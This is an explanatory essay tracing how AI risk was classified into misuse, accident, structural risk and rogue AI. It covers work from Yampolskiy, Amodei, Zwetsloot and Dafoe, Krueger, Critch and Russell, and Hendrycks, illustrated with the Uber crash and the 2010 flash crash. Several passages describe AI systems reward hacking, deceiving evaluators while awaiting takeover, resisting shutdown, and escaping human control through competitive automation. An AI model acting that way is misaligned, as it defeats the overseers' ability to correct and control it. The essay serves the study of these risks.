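# How "AI risk" was divided into misuse, accident, structural risk and rogue AI

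## From misuse and accident to structure, up to 2022

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes serious harm, whether through how people build it, how they use it or how it changes society. Researchers, companies and governments now usually divide these risks by the cause of the harm. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended. Many classifications add structural risk and rogue AI. Structural risk is harm that would remain likely even if any single person or system had behaved differently. Rogue AI is a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down.

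The term "AI risk" used to have a much narrower meaning. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, it meant mainly the danger from a machine far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Both argued that such a machine could be dangerous without a malicious programmer if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend, and was capable enough to achieve them. Whatever its final goal, it would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, and people might stand in the way of both. This could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of another disaster from which humanity could not recover.

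In this usage, "AI risk" specified both the cause of the harm and its size. Classifying risks by cause alone leaves out size, so a car that misjudges a junction and a superintelligence with the wrong goal can both count as accidents, and "AI risk" covers far more than it did.

### Yampolskiy's grid

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented what was, as far as he knew, the first systematic classification of how AI systems become dangerous. He started from Bostrom's idea of an AI hazard, in which the threat comes from the program's sophistication rather than from any machinery it initially controls. He then classified the pathways by when the system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and by four possible causes, which gives eight combinations. The examples below are his.

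| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a robot soldier, or a saboteur alters the code | A hacker reverses a sign in the code, and a system for curing cancer tries to maximize cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People pick up a complete AI program in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
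| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | The system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Most safety research at the time dealt with poor design. Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the greater danger, because someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every other kind of fault in it. He added that sceptics could dismiss design faults as side effects that might never appear, but could not dismiss deliberately designed harm in the same way.

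He also admitted that most of the problems would fit several cells, and that he had put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. The cells are therefore not mutually exclusive, and it is doubtful that they cover every possible case. Yampolskiy's "environment" consists of things like cosmic rays and alien signals. He did not list markets, rivalry between states or pressure from an employer among the causes, although he did remark in passing that AI systems that are safe individually might be dangerous in groups.

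The grid has remained in use because it is simple. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published risk classifications, used it as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy. In the paper, generating fake news with a language model for political gain falls under "on purpose, after deployment".

### Accident and misuse become a pair

Most discussion settled on a coarser division than Yampolskiy's, between misuse and accident. The "accident" half draws heavily on a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an accident as a situation in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

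The objective may be wrong. A robot rewarded only for cleaning will knock over a vase if that saves time (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision (reward hacking). In other cases the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically check it often (the problem of scalable oversight). For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Even with a correct objective, the learning process can fail. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or may carry habits that were harmless in an office onto a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues called these research problems safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

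Bostrom's concern, a superintelligence with a badly specified objective, counts as an accident under this definition, and Amodei and colleagues mentioned it. But they thought it encouraged imprecise speculation, and they preferred problems on which researchers could run experiments immediately. They also treated "accident risk" as roughly what the public meant by "AI safety". They listed misuse, which they called "abuse", as a related topic along with privacy and fairness.

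So misalignment became a kind of accident. Some later writers have separated the two again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reserves "accident" for harm that happens without anyone realizing the consequences, and "misalignment" for AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Another difficulty with the 2016 scheme is that it directs attention to the technical design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases to look for what such a framework leaves out.

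In February 2018, a group of 26 that included Amodei and Yampolskiy published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which dealt specifically with misuse. They defined malicious use as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and explicitly distinguished their subject from AI safety research, which studied unintended harm. They argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and open them to more people, make new attacks possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They examined these changes in digital security (automated hacking, or fraud with an imitated voice), physical security (swarms of small drones) and political security (surveillance and targeted propaganda).

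The vocabulary was still unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues called algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse, which the definitions above would rule out. More important for what followed, they left out indirect threats, such as those from mass unemployment, and threats from the interaction of people who mean no harm, such as competing developers who neglect safety in a race for advantage. They called these threats urgent but beyond the scope of their work.

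### The argument for a structural perspective

One of the 26 was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. A year later, he and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student at Yale, took up the excluded threats in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach, which they thought was useful but badly incomplete.

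Their argument starts from the idea that a harm has a chain of causes. People who think in terms of misuse focus on the person who misused the technology, while those who think in terms of accidents focus on the system that misbehaved. Both are looking at the last cause in the chain, so they tend to propose remedies that act there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and policy could intervene earlier in it.

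Calling a harm misuse or an accident suggests that a change in one agent, such as a less malicious user or a more careful engineer, would have made it much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They called this approach, which looks for the causes of harm in incentives and circumstances, a structural perspective.

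Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. The timetables for moving armies interlocked, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of a structural cause than as evidence of one.

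They then separated two directions of cause. In one, AI changes the structure in which people act. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side having second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. AI might help a state collect and process enough data to track a rival's missiles and submarines. The rival, fearing the loss of its deterrent, would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. AI would have raised the probability of the resulting war even if no AI system was involved in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario was. They saw the same mechanism in cyber conflict, where stronger offensive tools would increase the pressure to break into an opponent's networks early, and in the economy, where AI might favour very large firms or make personal data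 easier to profit from.

Existing structures also affect how people build and use AI. A military may know that an autonomous weapon is prone to accidents and deploy it anyway because an adversary's weapons react at machine speed. Regulators and courts can relieve this pressure within a country by binding everyone at once, but no authority stands above competing countries, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more work on shared norms and institutions. They also wanted engineers to be joined by historians and social scientists, who have long studied bad outcomes that nobody intended.

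### The Uber crash under three perspectives

Their example of structure acting on AI was the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

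Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They wrote that the engineers feared an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

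At that point the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had issued only preliminary findings, and its final report came nine months later. Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018) summarized the preliminary finding that Uber did not enable automatic braking while its vehicles were under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), changes the account of the crash in several respects.

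The commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

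The car also had two braking systems, which the article conflates. Volvo's factory system was off because Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's equipment. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's own software could also brake, but in an emergency it first waited one second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision it could no longer prevent.

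These reasons are technical, but the journalists Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, cited employees and documents for the claim that engineers disabled the braking partly to give the chief executive a smooth demonstration ride. According to Business Insider, Uber's leaders played down such reporting when an employee asked about it. Both explanations may be true, since unnecessary braking is a technical problem and also makes a demonstration look bad. Uber removed the incompatibility with Volvo's system within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which command should take priority. The problem could therefore be solved with time and effort, which are scarce when people are under pressure to show progress.

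Someone looking for misuse in this case would find nobody who intended harm. The closest candidate is the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone against company rules. The natural remedy is discipline, which Uber had already tried. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

"Accident" fits better, because the software failed to do what its designers wanted. It also leads to useful repairs: in Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software braked in time to prevent the crash. But the one-second delay was no malfunction. Engineers had chosen it and it worked as designed, which sits awkwardly with a definition that turns on unintended behaviour. (The machine-learning researcher David Krueger later objected to the word "accident" altogether.)

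From a structural perspective, the question is why so many safeguards were missing at once. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and supervisors seldom looked at the video of operators at work. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email which, if accurate, shows that a manager had warned the company's leadership about frequent accidents. However, in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted, another vehicle had hit Uber's. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calls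 the failures of car and operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" in IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test is whether a change in one agent would have prevented the harm. An attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to react, so a change in the operator's behaviour alone would probably have saved Herzberg. But it would not have removed the risk of a similar crash across the whole fleet. People are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and another operator, alone in the same seat for the same hours, might well have looked away too. The evidence for structural causes is thus good at the level of the company and the state, but weaker for competition in the market, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasized.

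### A perspective or a category?

The subtitle of their article, "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", looks like a list of three kinds of risk, and some people read it that way. In 2022 two researchers tried to clear this up. Structure, wrote Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, is first of all a perspective that one can take on any risk, accidents and misuse included. They used the Uber crash to make the point, since it has structural causes and is also at least partly an accident. (They wrote that a passenger died, which is wrong.)

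A question such as "what share of AI risk is structural?" therefore has no clear answer. Shares make sense only if each case is counted once. If the Uber crash counts as both an accident and structural, the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent, and if every risk has some structural cause, the structural share is 100 per cent. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Writers can still define structural risk as a category, for instance as the risks in which structural causes are especially important, if they say so and accept a vague boundary. Google DeepMind later defined it as a category. Clarke was more sceptical of such a category in a reply to a reader, writing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a mixture,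 and that it is unclear what "mostly" incentives would mean.

Clarke and Whittlestone did name two groups of risks, which correspond to the two directions of cause in the 2019 article. One group, "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", covers harms whose immediate cause need not involve AI. Examples include nuclear war after the loss of secure second-strike forces, and an engineered pandemic if AI has sped up the biotechnology behind it.

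"AI risks with structural causes" are harms that AI systems themselves cause and that incentives make more likely. Examples include the Uber crash and mass misinformation from a language model that its developers released to improve their reputation. The second example is also misuse, since somebody has to want the misinformation. The category also includes a slower version of the danger that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems to avoid falling behind their rivals, until the systems are in control. Clarke and Whittlestone classed this as neither accident nor misuse, because it could happen even if everyone involved were competent and well-meaning.

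## Responsibility as the dividing line: Krueger, Critch and Russell in 2023

Clarke and Whittlestone kept accident and misuse as categories and asked people to look for structural causes as well. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the categories themselves. On 30 January 2023 he published *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* on LessWrong, a web forum that many AI safety researchers read. He argued that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural in the way that climate change is, because developers release a technology without accounting for the harm to other people. He expected this to happen with any technology that has large side effects unless governments regulate it.

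Krueger objected that "accident" excuses people. When something goes wrong in such conditions, he argued, the developers should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He did not accept good intentions or a failure to predict the exact malfunction as an excuse. He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests a villain who got what he wanted, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. After readers responded, Krueger added that he objected more to treating the two words as the only options than to the words themselves.

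### What "accident" implies

Many of the replies concerned the ordinary meaning of "accident". John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said he usually took the word to mean a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industry. Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, since it suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. He worried that if people concentrate on blame, they will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution.

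Usage of the word "accident" varies. One reader said road safety specialists are giving it up because it implies that no one is to blame. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that a presidential commission investigated the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned plenty of blame.

Byrnes had a more important objection, which would apply whatever terms were used. He argued that people need a way to distinguish an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that kills everyone against the wishes of those who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers tend to assume that the second is meant, he said, even after many explanations. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the distinction was natural, whatever it was called. Bensinger would count a would-be dictator losing control of his own AI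 as an accident, because the dictator's aims make no difference to the result.

Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that to speak of what "the" developers intended is to assume a single system built by a single group. Byrnes himself gave an example that fits neither category, in which two countries each tell an AI system to win a war and the systems together kill everyone. In the comments on Krueger's post, he conceded that accident and misuse were not a good dichotomy for risks of this kind, but he considered such cases exceptions that can usually be set aside. Krueger thought they were the main problem, so the two disagreed about which disasters are likely as well as about terminology.

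The argument did not settle usage even on LessWrong, where another post, *Proposal*, recommended "accident risk" in May 2023 as the standard name for the danger from misaligned AI. It argued that the term would immediately make listeners think of heavy machinery, where society does not accept good intentions or one expert's brilliant plan as sufficient protection. One reader objected that a hostile and very capable system would make the situation more like a war. Another pointed out that an accident seems to be a departure from a safe normal course, whereas disaster might be the default outcome with AI.

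### Degrees of fault

One of Krueger's readers suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Bensinger feared that researchers would examine their own feelings, find nothing reckless there and conclude that the risk was low. Lawyers, however, have terms for several degrees of fault between malice and bad luck, and Krueger listed them in a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*:

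| Degree of fault | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm (roughly, misuse) |
| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | Knew that there was a chance of it |
| Negligence | Should have known that there was a chance |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know |

On this scale, "accident" has the narrow meaning Krueger took it to have, and the developers he had in mind fall into the three middle rows. Which row applies can depend heavily on evidence about what people were thinking, as the Uber crash shows. The engineers were reckless if they knew that a one-second delay before braking made a collision more likely, and negligent if they did not know but should have. Commenting on the claim that they had disabled an emergency brake, Krueger found it hard to imagine that they had not realized this would probably make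 the cars less safe.

However, the scale grades one person at a time. It does not help when hundreds of people in different companies each contribute a little to a harm, and it does not explain why so many of them accept the same risk.

### A tree with six types

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023), short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI". They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. They considered only harm to a whole society, or harm to individuals that is widespread enough to count as such. Most papers on these risks had dealt with a single misaligned system, and Critch and Russell wanted to include harm from many systems interacting and from the misuse of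 systems that work properly. When Critch (2023) announced the paper, he wrote that he hoped to make a case for using logically exhaustive arguments to find risks.

To make their classification exhaustive, with a place for every possible case, Critch and Russell borrowed from fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. The engineers start from a condition they want to avoid and divide it into cases by testing one thing at a time, such as whether a certain subsystem is working. If the branches at each point cover every possibility, every case can be followed to one of the tree's end points, called leaves, so the leaves together cover all the cases. Yes-or-no questions guarantee that the branches cover every possibility, because each case must fall under one answer or the other.

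Critch and Russell start with a case in which AI technology has caused harm on the scale of a society, then use five questions to sort such harm into six types.

1. Is a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, *diffusion of responsibility*: many separate creators contributed and none is uniquely accountable.
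2. Did the creators expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, *bigger than expected*. Examples are a leak from a laboratory and a research prototype that somebody puts to an unforeseen use.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, *worse than expected*: they wanted a large and usually beneficial effect, and got a harmful one by mistake.
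4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, *willful indifference*: they accepted widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence.
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, it is Type 5, *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is Type 6, *state weaponization*, which covers war, civil war and law enforcement.

The order of the questions matters, because each one applies only to cases that have passed all the earlier ones. Critch and Russell also warned that a tree can be exhaustive but useless. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case without helping anyone. They wanted their own tree judged by whether it reveals new risks or points to useful remedies.

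In Critch and Russell's taxonomy, Types 2 to 6 all depend on what the creators expected or intended, which makes sense only if there is an identifiable creator with a reasonably coherent view. Critch and Russell criticized Yampolskiy's grid for relying on the same assumption, and described Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out. The hedge works, but because Type 1 is defined by the absence of an identifiable creator, it can include cases with little else in common.

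### Harm without a responsible party

The main story for Type 1 is the "Production Web". A new algorithm can both plan and handle ordinary language. Competing software companies use it to build assistants for managers, and the managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Automated companies negotiate faster and sell more cheaply, so companies that keep people in central roles fall behind. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed. This goes well for a time, as goods become cheaper and many of the people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

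The automated companies prefer to deal with others that are equally fast. Those in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need, so they can operate without any outside input. They pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status. The software learned these objectives by imitating human executives, and nobody can read them from its parameters. Auditors cannot follow the companies' activities, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people must choose between a shutdown that may cause famine, a war against the companies, and extinction.

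Critch had first told this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he gave three versions. In one, companies automate their managers first. In another, they start with their engineers, and in the third, banks automate themselves to keep pace. All three end the same way because competitive pressure drives each of them. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to keep one member away. Similarly, correcting or closing a single AI company might achieve little, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had said about changing one agent.

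Critch and Russell cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a real precedent. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. (Their scheme covers algorithms in general, including ones that few people would now call AI.) Bart Chilton, a member of the US commission that regulates futures trading, described the sequence in *Crash Cart* (2010). Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. Traders who exploit price differences between markets moved to other exchanges, and the disruption spread within minutes. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", although Rooney (2010) reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that the regulators'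 staff had concluded that the one large sale set off the fall.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to charges that he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). He was spared further prison in 2020, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed". The crash is a less clear example than *TASRA* suggests, since it probably included some deliberate manipulation. It can still count as Type 1, where the test is whether anyone was *primarily* accountable, because one man's orders could hardly have moved the market so far if other companies' algorithms had not reacted.

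The crash is evidence that automated systems can do great damage together without anyone planning it. It doesn't support the later part of the Production Web story, in which humanity might be unable to step in, because people did step in and reversed most of the damage. Critch and Russell relied on analogies for that part. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

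To address Type 1, Critch and Russell wanted governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs, since a person cannot detect a slow harm such as traces of lead in each meal. Companies might have to report heavy use of computing power. Some institution would also need to monitor how automated systems interact across the world and check that people could still shut them down or redirect them. They thought this would require a new discipline combining engineering, economics, law and political theory.

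### Harm with a responsible party

The story of the "Indulging Advice Bot" illustrates Type 2. A chatbot for people under stress does well in a six-month trial, so its makers release a free version that works offline. More than half of all people in their twenties end up using it. The bot often advises users to get some distance from the source of their stress. Groups of friends who all receive this advice take it far more seriously than the isolated users in the trial did, and many leave their jobs or studies together. Critch and Russell recommended building systems that can predict and limit their own impact, and that act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. Even a kind suggestion, such as having lunch in Central Park, would cause a crush if a million copies of a bot made it.

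In the main example of Type 3, a very large technology company offers an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. It learns from whether users send its drafts. Users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might be jealous of their other plans. The assistant therefore learns to encourage secrecy and fear of giving offence. Over some years, a large part of the population becomes more distrustful, though nobody at the company designed or wanted this.

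The technical remedy here is alignment research, meaning work on making a system serve its users' interests. Critch and Russell discussed assistance games, in which the system is uncertain what a person wants and must learn it from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would then corrupt the information the system learns from. Critch and Russell acknowledged that the method can fail if designers set up the game wrongly, and that its simple form does not deal with technology that changes what people want. Serving a whole society is harder, because the makers, the users and everybody else want different things.

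For Type 4 they imagined "X-corp", which automatically tests variations of its product and keeps whatever attracts more users. The testing system ends up gaining users by getting existing ones to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps postponing any change to a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find no fault because nobody can understand the testing system. Better engineering would not be enough, since X-corp's managers have no reason to adopt it. Critch and Russell called for industry standards, continuing outside examination of effects on users, and AI systems whose decisions auditors can interpret.

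Critch and Russell thought weaponization so easy to imagine that they told no story about criminals and gave only examples, such as a delivery drone carrying explosives. To hinder criminals, they proposed scrambling a program's code so thoroughly that no one can strip out its safety checks, although the mathematically secure methods were still too slow for practical use. They had less to offer against states with strong laboratories of their own. AI might help negotiators find acceptable treaties or let rivals share control of a powerful system, which they admitted was a long shot.

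### Where the tree strains

Type 4 covers developers who want no harm but foresee it and carry on. Krueger had found this category missing, but it addresses only part of his complaint. On the legal scale, intent corresponds to Types 5 and 6, while oblique intent and most recklessness correspond to Type 4. Negligence falls outside Type 4 because the third question concerns what the creators expected, not what they should have expected. A developer who ignored every warning and sincerely believed the product was safe is therefore classed as Type 3, along with one who could not have known otherwise. Krueger had named rationalization as one of the likely causes of disaster, but this tree puts developers who convince themselves that their product is safe in a less blameworthy category.

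The email company's software and X-corp's learn much the same trick, but the two cases differ in what the company knew. If someone at the email company noticed the pattern and the managers did nothing, the case would move from Type 3 to Type 4, even though the product and the damage were the same. This makes sense if the purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible, and it also shows which remedy is no longer enough.

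Ordinary misuse is hard to place because the questions are about the technology's creators. If a terrorist uses a commercial chatbot whose makers meant well, the questions, taken literally, put the case in Type 2, 3 or 4. Critch and Russell clearly wanted Type 5 to include existing tools that fall into the wrong hands, but this works only if a person who modifies or redirects a system counts as one of its creators.

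Rogue AI has no type of its own either. If a misaligned system escapes its developers' control and takes over, the same behavior could fall under Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the developers expected or knew. The disaster is Type 2 if they thought the system was a minor research prototype, Type 3 if they expected it to transform society and believed it was safe, and Type 4 if they knew of a substantial risk and went ahead. Critch and Russell discussed deception and a system's incentive to avoid being switched off under Type 3. If the takeover resulted from many companies' systems acting together, it may be Type 1.

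Choosing between Type 3 and Type 4 would also be hard. A few weeks before *TASRA* appeared, leading scientists and AI executives signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". After a takeover, those executives would find it difficult to say that they had expected no substantial risk, which points to Type 4. But a person can believe that AI in general might cause extinction and that their own company's next system will not, which points back to Type 3. The difference would matter to a court or regulator, but much less to an engineer trying to prevent the takeover, because the technical problem is the same.

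Critch later drew a different tree with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considers only events that kill all or almost all people. The paper classifies these events by whether an intent to kill lay behind them and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one on the list, which makes the categories mutually exclusive. A machine that decides to exterminate people has its own category, regardless of whether its developers were careful, negligent or indifferent. Their state of mind now affects the classification only if they meant to kill.

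## Four sources of catastrophe: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside in 2023

*TASRA* sorted disasters by who was accountable for them. In the same month, June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which organized risks by where people could intervene. The paper was written for a general audience and named four sources of risk, each with a different kind of cause. Unlike the division into accident and misuse, its scheme covers only catastrophes, meaning devastation on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover.

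| Source | Cause | Main hazards | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Engineered pandemics, deliberately released AI agents, mass persuasion, permanent concentration of power | Biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, detection of misuse, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare, automatic escalation, mass unemployment, dependence on AI | Safety regulation, human control of key decisions, international agreements, public control of general-purpose AI |
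| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accidents in development, leaked or stolen models, ignored warnings | Outside testing, evidence of safety before training, internal audits, information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Systems that exploit flawed goals, acquire new ones, seek power or deceive people | A ban on the riskiest uses, an international off switch, liability for cloud providers, research on control |

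The four causes come from Yampolskiy's grid, although his "environment" meant things like cosmic rays and here it means competition.

### Malicious use, races and organizations

The case for worrying about bioterrorism rests on a count of people. Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They reasoned that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, which AI assistants could multiply many times. They also described an experiment from 2022, in which researchers took a system for designing drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. (A candidate molecule is still a long way from a weapon, because somebody has to make it and spread it.)

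A government could defend against terrorists by watching everyone and limiting powerful AI to a few trusted groups, but it would then also have the tools for a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Hendrycks and colleagues counted this as misuse too. They called it a "top-down" risk, in contrast to the "bottom-up" risk from terrorists, and wanted to balance the defences against each.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside considered AI races the most serious of the four risks, and thought a failure to coordinate and stop them would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They imagined a military leader who believes that handing weapons to AI brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, perhaps fatally for humanity, and that holding back brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. A rational leader, they argued, might accept the first risk. If the weapons remove any chance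 of defeat, that choice minimises expected loss only if the leader considers extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. This would be a strange judgement for humanity as a whole, but less so for a government that expects defeat to destroy it. Once several countries have automated their defences, one false alarm could also start a "flash war", like the flash crash of 2010 but with no way to reverse the damage.

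Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Ford, losing sales to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that competition also exposes AI systems to natural selection, which operates wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many kinds, base new models on successful ones and copy their rivals. Selection would then favour systems that gain influence at people's expense, for instance by being hard to switch off. The paper calls such systems "selfish" without implying a motive, so a program that puts people out of work counts even if it has no concept of a person. People do the selecting and could choose safer systems, but Hendrycks and colleagues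 replied that companies choose whatever competes best. They said that even OpenAI and Anthropic, which began with safety or the public good as their stated aim, had turned to commerce to keep up.

Organizational risks are those that remain when no one is acting maliciously or racing competitors. The shuttle *Challenger*, for example, exploded in 1986, when the space race had largely faded. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. In a less grave example from AI, OpenAI researchers training a model to write uplifting text accidentally flipped the sign of its reward, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. Yampolskiy had imagined a hacker making the same change deliberately.

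Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, Hendrycks and colleagues held that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, so organizations should focus on stopping small ones from growing. They wanted developers to prove that a system is safe before training it, instead of waiting for others to prove it dangerous, and to assign at least 30 per cent of their research scientists to safety. They counted research as safety work only if it reduced overall risk by improving safety relative to general ability, which few organizations measured. Training a chatbot on users' preferences, for example, makes it less offensive, but also more capable and therefore more dangerous in the wrong hands.

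### What makes an AI rogue

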